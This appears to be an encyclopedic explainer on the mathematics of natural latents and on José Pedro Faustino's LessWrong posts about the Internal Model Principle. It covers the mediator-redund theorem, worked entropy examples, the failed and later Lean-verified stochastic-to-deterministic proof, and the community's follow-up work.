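# José Pedro Faustino's LessWrong posts on the mathematics of natural latents

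## What natural latents are and the theorem behind them

José Pedro Faustino has written posts on the discussion site LessWrong that formalize natural latents. He contributes to Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they model the world). In May 2025 he was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo and had done some research in partial differential equations, according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page. John Wentworth and David Lorell introduced natural latents, which are hidden variables that two agents with different models of the same world can translate between. Most of the theory depends on one short theorem.

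### The translation question

A probabilistic model of the world usually contains observables and latent variables, or latents. The observables, X1, X2 and so on, are the quantities an agent can measure. The agent does not observe latents directly but uses them to explain the observables, as the bias of a die explains why sixes keep coming up. Two models can therefore make exactly the same predictions but have entirely different internal structures, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized.

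Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the difficulty into a question about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2 and agree on where one observable stops and the other starts. The agents may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent that fully explains any dependence between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's.

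In the running example of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same string with a large neural network that makes the same predictions. Let X1 be the first 100 numbers and X2 the next 100. If a researcher finds activations in the network that account for all the dependence between X1 and X2, those activations must encode the bias of Alice's die, at least approximately, though they may also encode other things. This conclusion needs an argument, because nobody designed the network to represent a die.

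### Measuring information

The argument uses three quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits; a fair coin flip has one bit. Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation* that H(A) is close to the average length of the shortest code that records the outcomes of A. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. It is zero exactly when B determines A, and learning more never raises it on average.

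Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the number of bits of information A and B share once one knows C. It equals H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), and is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C.

KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. In coding terms, it is the average number of bits wasted per outcome by using a code built for Q on data that follow P.

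### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if the two are independent once one knows L:

I(X1;X2|L) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a mediator. All the information that X1 and X2 share has to go through it.

Redundancy is the less familiar condition. In its deterministic form, each observable alone is enough to work out the latent:

H(L|X1) = H(L|X2) = 0.

A latent that meets this condition is a redund. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bicycle in a photograph, since one can read the color off any of several small patches of the picture. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, exactly or within a stated error.

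The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Suppose X1 and X2 are the detailed molecular states of two chunks of gas, some distance apart in a container at thermal equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because either chunk is large enough to give a precise estimate of it. The temperature also mediates, because the two molecular states are close to independent once it is known. The chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles any other connection between them.

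Other variables in the same container meet only one of the conditions. The complete molecular state of the first chunk is trivially a mediator, but nobody could recover it from the second chunk. A variable that records only whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C is a redund, but it leaves the chunks dependent, because a precise temperature reading from one would still improve predictions about the other. A natural latent holds exactly the information the observables share, while a mediator can include more and a redund can leave some out.

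There is also a weaker, stochastic form of redundancy:

I(L;X2|X1) = I(L;X1|X2) = 0.

The stochastic redundancy condition requires only that, once either observable is known, the other adds no information about the latent L. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature plus some independent random noise. The noise can't be determined from any chunk of gas, so the deterministic condition fails. But a second chunk adds no information about the noise, so the stochastic condition can still hold. Both kinds of natural latent must satisfy mediation, but a stochastic natural latent needs only this weaker redundancy condition, while a deterministic one needs the stronger. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because I(L;X2|X1) can never exceed H(L|X1).

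### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem concerns two latents at once, a mediator L and a redund R. In the exact case, L determines R. The version that allows for error is:

H(R|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows L. The three terms on the right are the amounts by which L fails to mediate and R fails to be redundant. If all three are zero, the left side is also zero.

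The proof takes three steps. Start by splitting the uncertainty about R, given L, into the part that X1 would remove and the part that X1 would leave:

H(R|L) = I(R;X1|L) + H(R|L,X1).

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because no longer conditioning on L cannot reduce uncertainty on average. H(R|X1) is one of the three terms of the bound.

It remains to deal with I(R;X1|L), the information R carries about X1 beyond what L already gives. The pair (R, X2) tells at least as much about X1 as R does alone, and the chain rule for mutual information divides what the pair tells into two pieces:

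I(R;X1|L) ≤ I(R,X2;X1|L) = I(X1;X2|L) + I(R;X1|L,X2).

The piece I(X1;X2|L) is the mediation error.

Finally, the information R shares with X1 cannot exceed the uncertainty about R, so I(R;X1|L,X2) is at most H(R|L,X2), which is at most H(R|X2). Adding the three terms gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell explain this intuitively. Information can pass between X1 and X2 only through the mediator. The redund is fully available in both X1 and X2, so it must have passed through the mediator and can be read off there.

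The first term on the right-hand side involves only L and the observables, and the other two involve only R and the observables. This is convenient for translation because, if L belongs to Bob and R to Alice, each can compute their own terms from their own model without knowing how the two latents relate. The bound assumes that the two models agree exactly on the observables X1 and X2.

### A worked example

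Let C, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits. The observables X1 = (C, N1) and X2 = (C, N2) share the bit C, and each has its own bit of noise. Let R = C. Each observable determines R, so H(R|X1) = H(R|X2) = 0.

Now let L be a slightly corrupted copy of C, flipped with probability 0.01. Someone who knows L is 99% sure of C, and the uncertainty that remains is

H(R|L) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

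The mediation error is also about 0.081 bits. Given L, X1 and X2 share only what remains uncertain about C, so I(X1;X2|L) = H(C|L). Both sides of the bound therefore equal about 0.081 bits, so no general bound in these three terms could multiply the mediation error by a factor less than 1.

The bound can also be loose, because it includes all of the mediation error, even the part unrelated to R. For example, if X1 and X2 shared a second fair bit D, then L = C would determine R = C perfectly but leave one bit of mediation error, because X1 and X2 would still share D.

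The table compares latents in the original three-bit world, where C is the only shared bit. F is another fair coin, which Alice tosses privately. Each redundancy column gives the larger of the two observables' errors.

| Latent L | Mediation error (bits) | Deterministic redundancy error (bits) | Stochastic redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, that is (C, N1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
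| C flipped with probability 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| (C, F) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only C is an exact deterministic natural latent. The pair (C, F) is an exact stochastic natural latent. If Alice's latent is (C, F) and Bob's is C, Bob has everything her latent could tell him about the observables, but he cannot find out how her private coin landed. The weaker stochastic condition therefore does not guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

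What survives is a weaker guarantee. The steps of the proof above, with mutual information in place of entropy, give

I(R;X1,X2|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + I(R;X2|X1) + I(R;X1|X2),

so that a good mediator leaves R with almost nothing to add about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents*, as it stood in March 2025, had a guarantee of this kind: Alice's latent was a stochastic function of Bob's. Bob could draw a random value with the right probabilities, but he could not recover the value Alice actually had.

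This version also assumes that R and L are independent given the observables. Without that assumption, the result can fail. Suppose L = (C, F), and R is 1 when N1 and F differ and 0 when they match. On its own, R is a fair coin flip independent of X1 and X2, so it passes the stochastic test for redundancy. But given F, R determines N1, so it carries a full bit about X1 that L lacks. Deterministic redundancy excludes this case because it requires R to be a function of the observables, which leaves R no randomness of its own.

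Wentworth set out the deterministic form on LessWrong in July 2024, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, and the 2025 paper uses it throughout. It is harder to determine whether one can always replace an approximate stochastic natural latent with an approximate deterministic one, and Wentworth and Lorell's first proof failed.

### The 2025 statement and its error measure

In the paper, Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for any number of observables and draw its conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show how a joint distribution factors into simpler pieces. They measure every error as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram implies. For mediation, the diagram has arrows from L to each observable. With two observables, the error is the divergence from P[L, X1, X2] to P[L]·P[X1|L]·P[X2|L], which equals I(X1;X2|L). To express "B determines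 A", they draw B with arrows to two copies of A. The copies are always equal, so they can be independent given B only if B fixes their value. The error here is H(A|B).

In this notation the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is an upper bound on both redundancy errors. This is the inequality above with the larger redundancy error used for both redundancy terms.

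The paper's proof uses diagrams and relies on the Dangly Bit Lemma: adding a copy of A as a child of B in any diagram increases the diagram's error by at most H(A|B) bits. The proof starts with the mediation diagram, adds one copy of R as a child of X1 and another as a child of X2, and sums the errors. In the resulting diagram, L sits between the two copies of R, so L approximately determines R.

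Rounding both redundancy errors up to a single ε_red can double the result. In the paper's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, which records which side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is a near-redund, because the first batch gives it exactly and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from cases where the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. The formula with a single ε_red gives 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the terms separate gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave to the reader as an exercise.

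### Why Alice's latent must also be a mediator

The theorem answers half of the translation question. If Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator, hers is a function of his. The paper's second theorem adds a converse. When Alice's latent is a mediator, it is a function of every mediator Bob might use if and only if it is a natural latent.

The converse has a short proof. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent. Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it, so X1 is a mediator, and by the same reasoning so is X2. If Alice's latent is a function of every possible mediator, it must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is what redundancy means. The argument also works approximately. If no mediator leaves more than δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then neither observable does.

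That argument cannot show that Alice's latent mediates, because translatability alone is equivalent to redundancy. A constant, for example, is a function of everything, so it translates perfectly into any model Bob might have, yet the table gives it a mediation error of one bit. The paper therefore assumes mediation at the outset, which is reasonable enough, since a latent that explains nothing is of little use to Alice.

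Because Alice's latent is also a mediator, it determines every redund in Bob's model. It is therefore the largest redund as well as the smallest mediator. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling.

The "only if" half depends heavily on Bob being free to choose his latent. An agent who uses the raw data X1 as a latent has not explained very much, so one could reasonably want to exclude such agents. If the range of Bobs were narrower, other latents of Alice's might also translate. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general when Bob is not constrained further. The "if" half does not depend on this freedom, and it is what matters to someone who has found a natural latent and wants to know what it guarantees.

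### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. If L is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, the two functions must agree with probability 1, which puts a deterministic constraint on the observables. An exact natural latent exists only when such a constraint accounts for all the dependence between them. For example, two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. Every combination of values can occur, so only a constant can be computed from either bit alone, and a constant leaves 0.53 bits of dependence unexplained. If L is X1 itself, it mediates perfectly, but knowing X2 still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about L.

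In practice, the interesting cases are approximate, and how one groups the data matters. A single roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the next 500 as X2, each of which gives a decent estimate. Grouping does not eliminate the error, though. For a coin, doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, so the second half adds roughly half a bit about the bias however long the halves are. The deterministic condition is even harder to meet, because a bias is a real number and no finite number of flips determines all of its digits. Carol's median does much better because it is so coarse, but it leaves out most of the information the two batches share.

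## What Faustino's posts define and prove, and how readers answered

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* list (as of September 2026) and *Natural Abstraction* list (as of February 2026) show no natural latents post under Faustino's name. Both lists omit the names on coauthored posts, so it remains unconfirmed whether he helped write any on natural latents. The two posts that are certainly his, from 8 February and 30 April 2025, are about a different theorem, the Internal Model Principle, which comes from control theory, the study of how to keep a system in a desired state.

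People often state the principle as "a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment", according to an explainer that Dovetail lists without a byline in *Our Writings*. Faustino's motivating case is a chemical plant that has to stay at a constant temperature while the temperature outside changes. A controller could respond after the outside temperature changes, or it could adjust the heaters and air conditioning at the same moment. The second option is possible only if the controller's own states somehow follow the same course as the weather, and the theorem gives conditions under which those states must do so.

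Faustino wrote the posts with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, during an agent foundations fellowship with Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail. According to Dovetail, he had first heard about AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students, and later created and taught a deep learning program for its alumni. Cai and Wonham had already stated the general theorem in their 2019 book on the control of discrete-event systems. Faustino's contribution is mostly expository. He gives a simpler version with an elementary proof, provides a set of examples, and discusses why the theorem falls short of what agent foundations researchers want.

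### The simplified theorem

The first post describes a system and an observer. The system has a set of states X and a rule α that takes each state to the next one. Time moves in steps and nothing is random. A function γ takes each state of the system to what the observer sees, which is also the observer's own state. In Faustino's illustration, the system is a very powerful AI and the observer is a friendly AI that oversees it, though he warns readers not to get too caught up in the analogy.

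The feedback condition requires the observer's present state to determine its next state. If two states of the system look the same now, they must still look the same one step later:

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

Under this condition there is exactly one rule α_C for the observer's states that satisfies

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x.

One can therefore update the system and then look at it, or look first and then update the observer, and get the same answer.

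The proof defines α_C(c), for each observer state c, as γ(α(x)), where x is any system state that looks like c. The choice of x makes no difference, because the feedback condition guarantees that every such x leads to the same next observation. No other rule can satisfy the equation, since the equation fixes α_C at every observer state.

Faustino's first example is a robot that moves one unit to the right along the integers at each step, while the observer sees only whether its position is even or odd. Even always leads to odd and odd to even, so the feedback condition holds and α_C alternates between the two. The observer's rule is accurate, but it doesn't capture that the robot keeps moving to the right. Faustino wants a stronger notion of a model, so he adds a second condition.

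### Observability, and why the result is too strong

The second condition, observability, requires every starting state to produce a different sequence of observations

γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α(α(x))), …

Any two different starting states must produce different outputs at some step, though their outputs may match at first. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because positions 2 and 4 both produce even, odd, even, odd forever.

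Faustino illustrates observability with numbers between 0 and 1 written in binary. The rule α doubles the number and discards the whole part, which shifts every digit one place to the left. At each step, the observer sees only the first digit after the point. If the starting number is 0.1011…, the observer sees 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, eventually receiving every digit of that number.

But this second example fails the feedback condition. The numbers 0.00… and 0.01… both begin with 0, but the next observation is 0 for one and 1 for the other. So each of the post's two examples meets one condition and breaks the other. An example that meets both is hard to find because if γ(x) = γ(y), the feedback condition makes x and y look the same at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. Observability then forces x and y to be the same state. The observer therefore sees the system's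 complete state from the first observation, and what the observer sees is the same system with different labels.

Faustino says that this is too strong. An overseer with perfect information has nothing left to infer. It also must have exactly as many states as the system it oversees, but he expects the more powerful AI to have more states than its overseer.

The feedback condition closely resembles deterministic redundancy, although Faustino uses only sets and functions here, not probabilities. Give the starting state a probability distribution, and let C0 and C1 be the first two observations. The feedback condition implies H(C1|C0) = 0, just as redundancy requires H(L|X1) = 0. For the robot, H(C1|C0) is zero, but if the robot is equally likely to start at any position from 0 to 7, the whole infinite sequence of observations reveals only one of the three bits needed to locate it. With fair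 random binary digits, the full sequence reveals the starting state completely, but the first observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about the second.

### The general theorem

In the second post, Faustino presents Cai and Wonham's version, which weakens the assumptions in two ways. X is now the state of the whole world, including an environment and a controller, and γ gives the controller's state. The controller also needs to meet the feedback condition only within a set K of good states, such as those in which the plant is at the right temperature. Outside K, it may depend on the environment to any degree, which allows for a period of learning.

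The environment has its own set of states and its own rule, α_E. A function i places each environment state e in the world, with different environment states going to different world states. Faustino requires the two rules to agree:

i(α_E(e)) = α(i(e)).

Let S be the set of world states that i reaches. Because the rules agree, a world in S stays in S. The new regulation condition requires all of S to lie inside K, so that the controller does its job whatever the environment does.

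| | Simplified theorem | General theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback condition | Holds for every state in X | Holds for states in K |
| Regulation condition | None | S lies inside K |
| Observability | Separates all states in X | Separates all states in S |
| Result | γ is one-to-one on X | γ is one-to-one on S |

The proof follows the same path. One defines α_C as before, but picks x from K. This works only if every controller state occurs in some good state, an assumption that Faustino makes explicit only later in the post. Regulation then ensures that the equation for α_C holds throughout S, which gives

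α_C(γ(i(e))) = γ(i(α_E(e))).

The controller's rule therefore tracks the environment's rule. For the last row of the table, if two states in S look the same to the controller, both stay in S, so the feedback condition applies at every step and they look the same forever. Observability then implies that they are the same state.

This removes the main defect of the simplified theorem. The controller no longer needs perfect information about everything, and it can have far fewer states than the world, though it must have at least as many as the environment.

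Much still depends on what the modeler counts as part of the environment. Faustino gives the example of a plant whose reactions depend on the outside temperature, the outside pressure and the quality of the water supply. If the modeler leaves out the water quality, the theorem may still apply, but the controller may run the plant badly.

The theorem also requires more of a model than the theory of natural latents does. A faithful model, in Faustino's sense, preserves every difference between environment states. The temperature of a gas discards almost every difference between molecular states, which is why it is useful. So even where the theorem applies, it doesn't explain why an agent would form coarse concepts like temperature.

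### An agent and a target on a ring

Faustino's worked example has N squares in a ring. A target moves one square to the right at each step. The agent moves right too if it is on the target's square, and otherwise stays put. A world state is a pair (i, j), where i is the target's position and j is the agent's. The controller's state is j, and the good states are those with i = j.

Take N = 5, with the target on square 3 and the agent on square 1. The world goes through

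(3,1), (4,1), (0,1), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), …

The agent waits until the target comes around, then travels with it. There are 25 world states but only five agent states, so γ is far from one-to-one on the whole world.

The feedback condition fails there as well. The agent is on square 1 in both (1,1) and (3,1), but it moves to 2 in the first case and stays in the second. The condition holds within K, because an agent on square 1 always moves to square 2. The rule α_C is therefore "add one, and go from 4 back to 0", which is the same as the target's rule.

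Faustino's check of this example has a gap. He derives observability from the feedback condition, the regulation condition and the fact that the world never leaves S. But all three would hold even if γ gave the same value for every state, and then the controller could not tell any two states apart. Observability does hold on the ring, because within K the agent's position equals the target's, so any two different states look different immediately.

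Faustino illustrates the theorem with a dog chasing a beetle. One kind of dog runs to where the beetle was and always arrives too late, while another kind understands how the beetle moves and runs to where it will be. He concludes that a dog that meets the theorem's conditions must be the second kind.

The regulation condition does rule out the late dog, if "good" means being on the beetle's square. But the theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that someone who knows only the agent's current state can predict its next one. It does not guarantee that the agent has stopped looking at the target, because it describes only the sequence of states, and different mechanisms can produce the same sequence. On the ring, the agent's rule makes it check at every step whether the target is on its square. Within K, an agent that added one to the target's position would behave identically to one that ignored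 the target and added one to its own position.

### The response and the problems Faustino left open

Faustino wrote that non-trivial examples of the theorem were really hard to find, particularly ones that satisfy both feedback and observability, and he asked readers to post any they knew of. As of September 2026, neither post had any comments on LessWrong. The first had 21 points and the second had 15.

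Faustino's own criticisms are the most substantial available. He notes that the rules are deterministic, so the theorem can't represent decisions under uncertainty. He thinks this may matter less than it seems, because the theorem is about systems that have already settled down, many of which he expects to be at least approximately deterministic.

A more serious difficulty is that the controller is hardly an agent. Faustino had hoped to use the principle as a selection theorem, a result about what kind of agent a given selection pressure will produce. He was especially interested in the agent structure problem, the question of when a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with an internal model and a search process. Altair had sketched a formal version in which each policy gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much agent structure it has. The hope is to prove that a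 policy that performs well across many environments scores at least 1 − ε, with ε shrinking toward zero in some suitable limit. Any such result has to exclude giant lookup tables, which could perform very well with almost no agent structure by listing the best move for every situation.

Faustino gives two reasons why the Internal Model Principle does not fit this scheme. First, it has no measure of performance, and its conditions allow only one rule α_C, so there are no better or worse policies to compare. Second, the controller has no effect on the environment. He compares it to a self-driving car that leaves the environment in the same state whether it drives or stands still.

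He proposed two extensions, one for each problem. The first would show that systems that approximately regulate their internal state must have approximate models of their environments. The second would cover controllers that regulate the environment itself. He proved neither and did not define "approximate" for regulation or models.

The approximate version is unlikely to follow from small changes to the existing proof, because that proof applies the feedback condition again at every future step. If each controller state leaves up to ε bits of uncertainty about the next one, the same argument bounds the uncertainty after n steps only by nε, which grows without limit. Observability may require a long sequence of observations to tell two states apart, so an approximate theorem would have to keep these errors from accumulating or require the states to be distinguishable within a fixed number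 of steps.

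## The open problem of replacing a stochastic latent with a deterministic one

Faustino did not prove the approximate version of his theorem. A separate approximation problem for natural latents stayed open until August 2026. Two researchers on a Dovetail project found a flaw in the first published proof.

Suppose a latent L is nearly a stochastic natural latent, with a small total error

ε = I(X1;X2|L) + I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2).

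Must there also be a latent D that is nearly a deterministic natural latent, with

I(X1;X2|D) + H(D|X1) + H(D|X2) ≤ Cε,

where C is one fixed number for every distribution? If the allowed error could grow with the size of the observables, instead of having to shrink with ε, the answer would be a trivial yes. A constant latent always has total error I(X1;X2), and a copy of X1 always has total error H(X1|X2), but for large observables both can run to thousands of bits however small ε is.

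A positive answer would let researchers use the weaker condition and still get the stronger guarantee. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, because the definition only requires three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But only the deterministic kind guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell had based an earlier conference paper on stochastic latents to keep it general, and they disliked the caveat this added to every result.

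### The exact case and the bounty

When the conditions hold exactly, a stochastic natural latent can be replaced with a deterministic one. Linking each value of X1 to every value of X2 that can occur with it sorts the values into blocks. By the redundancy conditions, linked values each give the same probabilities for L, so those probabilities are the same throughout a block. No value of L can occur in two blocks, because mediation would then let an X1 from one block occur with an X2 from the other. L therefore determines the block. Within a block, L gives no further information about X1 and X2, so by mediation they are independent there. Either observable also determines the block, so the block label is the deterministic natural latent.

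This argument fails with even the slightest error. If two fair bits, X1 and X2, agree except one time in a million, all four combinations can occur, so there is only one block. Its label is therefore constant and has a mediation error of almost one bit. Yet using X1 itself as D gives a total error of only about 0.00002 bits.

On April 21, 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that covers approximation. An example with coins shows why this is difficult. Suppose 32 coins have chances of heads that rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and are labeled in order with five binary digits. One coin is picked at random, and X1 and X2 are each the number of heads in 200 flips of it. The full label mediates exactly between X1 and X2, but 200 flips can't reliably distinguish neighboring coins whose chances of heads are near one half, because those chances differ by about 0.032 and the sampling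 error is about 0.035. Dropping the last digits makes the rest of the label easier to infer from either batch of flips, but leaves more dependence between the batches. A proof has to show that some compromise of this kind always works.

### The attempted proof

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof on August 22, 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They claimed that errors of at most ε in the stochastic conditions would become errors of at most 9ε in the deterministic ones.

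The proof begins by resampling the latent, which means discarding its value and drawing a new one, L′, using only X2. In one reader's example, L is the temperature of a room, X1 is goose bumps and X2 is a foggy mirror. Resampling then means looking at the mirror and drawing a temperature at random from those that fit its state. By construction, the goose bumps give no further information about L′ once the mirror's state is known, so I(L′;X1|X2) = 0.

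The other two errors may grow. Wentworth and Lorell relied on a lemma from an earlier post, under which resampling raises the remaining redundancy error by at most a constant factor. They used the same lemma to bound the mediation error. It also applies with X1 in the role of the latent, because drawing a new latent from X2 gives the same joint distribution as keeping L and drawing a new X1 from X2.

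The next step improves L′ until reducing any error would increase another. Wentworth and Lorell used calculus to find that, at such an optimum, any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of X2 give the same probabilities for the observables. Merging them therefore increases none of the errors. After all the mergers, each value of X2 occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. For any function D of X2, I(D;X2|X1) equals H(D|X1), so the small stochastic error is now a small deterministic one.

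The second half needs a latent that meets one redundancy condition exactly and the other conditions approximately. Only the lemma supplied one.

### Terms that do not vanish

In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen reported in a comment that the lemma's proof was wrong. He and Harwood had been trying to improve the lemma's bound and found the flaw after about 20 hours of work (Harwood and Gillen 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

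The proof scaled most of the probabilities down together and then replaced the KL divergence with the leading term of a series:

KL(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

This works when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1. Scaling both down by the same factor shrinks their difference but doesn't change their ratio.

Let P(X=0) = 4z and Q(X=0) = z, with X=1 otherwise. For small z, the KL divergence is about 2.55z nats, while the estimate is 2z. At z = 0.01, the divergence is 0.0259 and the estimate is 0.0205. At z = 0.0001, they are 0.000255 and 0.000200. The ratio of the divergence to the estimate stays near 1.27 as z shrinks.

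In the first reply, one of the lemma's authors suggested that the gap might be harmless because the dropped terms still go to zero. They do, but the term that the proof keeps goes to zero just as fast. The error can also be larger than the factor of 1.27. If P(X=0) is a million times Q(X=0), the true divergence is about 6.4 times the estimate, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

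The lemma itself is also false. Gillen and Harwood had a numerical counterexample in which the new redundancy error was more than ten times the larger of the two original ones. Within days, people in the thread had posted versions in which the ratio went to infinity.

A simpler example shows the same failure. Let X2 be 1 with a small probability s, and otherwise 0. Let X1 be 0 when X2 is 0, and a fair coin flip when X2 is 1. If L = X1, two of the three stochastic errors are zero, and the third is I(L;X1|X2) = s bits.

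Now resample L from X2. When X2 is 1, L′ is a fresh coin flip that has nothing to do with X1. The new redundancy error, I(L′;X2|X1), is about

s × (¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.36) bits.

That is 2.0 times the original total error for s = 0.01, 5.3 times for s = 10⁻⁶ and 10.3 times for s = 10⁻¹². The increase comes from the outcome X1 = 0, L′ = 1. This outcome never happened before resampling, so it added nothing to the original errors, but now it happens with probability s/4. When it does, L′ implies that X2 is 1, which was very unlikely given X1 alone.

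This example does not contradict the conjecture, because L is already a deterministic natural latent with total error s. Resampling L removed that property.

### Attempts at repair

In the announcement of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell added a notice that the proof had a fatal flaw. Meanwhile, they tried to repair the lemma. One idea was to average out the latent before measuring the error, so that only predictions about the observables would count. But once the latent is averaged out, every latent satisfies the redundancy conditions perfectly, so the conditions rule nothing out.

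They also tried a chaining conjecture, in which a distribution is forced to satisfy one of the conditions and the result is then forced to satisfy another. They conjectured that the total distance from the original is at most a constant times the sum of the errors from forcing each condition separately. Lorell found numerically that this fails for arbitrary diagrams. With help from a language model, the authors proved that it holds for the two redundancy conditions with a constant of 1.

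This true case does not restore the lemma, because it measures distance from the original distribution and the lemma requires distance from the resampled one. In the example above, when s is one in a million, the distance is about 0.86s bits from the original distribution and about 5.3s bits from the resampled one.

A different error measure does work. On October 31, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another through a third can never be a shortcut. KL divergence has no such property. If a is the original error in the condition that resampling makes exact, and b is the original error in one of the other conditions,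 the new error in that other condition is at most

(2√a + √b)².

This is never more than 5(a + b).

Lorell was unsure whether to switch from KL divergence to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. KL divergence has a clear meaning in coding terms, and the bound for mediators and redunds uses it. Switching would have meant finding an equally good reason for the new measure and reworking results that already held.

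### Evidence that the conjecture was true

Harwood and Gillen then spent months on the original conjecture, and their searches found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For observables with three values each, the highest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79, though such searches easily get stuck on suboptimal latents.

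Two fair bits that agree 89% of the time come very close to the 1.82 ratio. A constant latent and a copy of X1 each have a total error of 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent L does better if it matches the observables 95% of the time when they agree and is a fair coin flip when they differ. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is 0.10 bits, for a total of about 0.275 bits. The randomness helps because it lets L carry part of the information the bits share without copying either one.

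For pairs of fair bits, Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof. They showed that no small change improves their stochastic latent, but they did not rule out a very different latent that beats it. They also hoped to show that the stochastic error is always at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1), because a constant or a copy of one variable can always achieve an error that small. A comment on their post rules out this bound. If two strings share their first k random bits and each then has k independent bits, all three quantities equal k, but the shared half is an exact natural latent, with zero error.

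In 2026, Grisha Pochuev ruled out another possible approach. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, from May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had asked whether there is always an approximate maximal redund, one that captures the information in every other redund. A positive answer would have settled the stochastic question too. Pochuev found a counterexample in which X1 is a random string of n bits and X2 is a copy that is entirely erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redund with an error of ε, but a redund that keeps all the bits, even when X2 is erased, has an error of nε. Pochuev used this to prove that no fixed constants can work. Wentworth valued the result at $300.

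### The proof of August 2026

Lorell proved the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture on August 11, 2026, after spending about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean, where a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values, and D can always be an exact function of the pair (X1, X2). Before the proof appeared, one reader had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture. The proof carried over to that statement, so it is unlikely that the models proved something subtly different.

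The first value of C was 1771. Readers working with AI models reduced it to 698 and later to 96. Another reader found that C cannot be below 1.948, which is slightly higher than any value found in Harwood and Gillen's searches. A Lean proof also covers more than two observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

The size of C matters. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees that a deterministic latent exists with a total error of at most 0.96 bits. This bound is barely useful for a pair of single bits, because a constant latent never has an error above one bit. With C = 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits.

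The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. One reader would have preferred a version in which D mediates at least as well as L and only the redundancy errors grow, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. It uses the bits that agree 89% of the time and an L that reveals X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. This L has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors totaling 0.005 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, slightly more than L's, and any other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.50 bits, a hundred times those of L. Making L reveal X1 even more rarely makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

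Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose. It shows that D exists but gives no convenient way to construct it from L, so he is still looking for a simpler, constructive proof and a constant between about 2 and 5.
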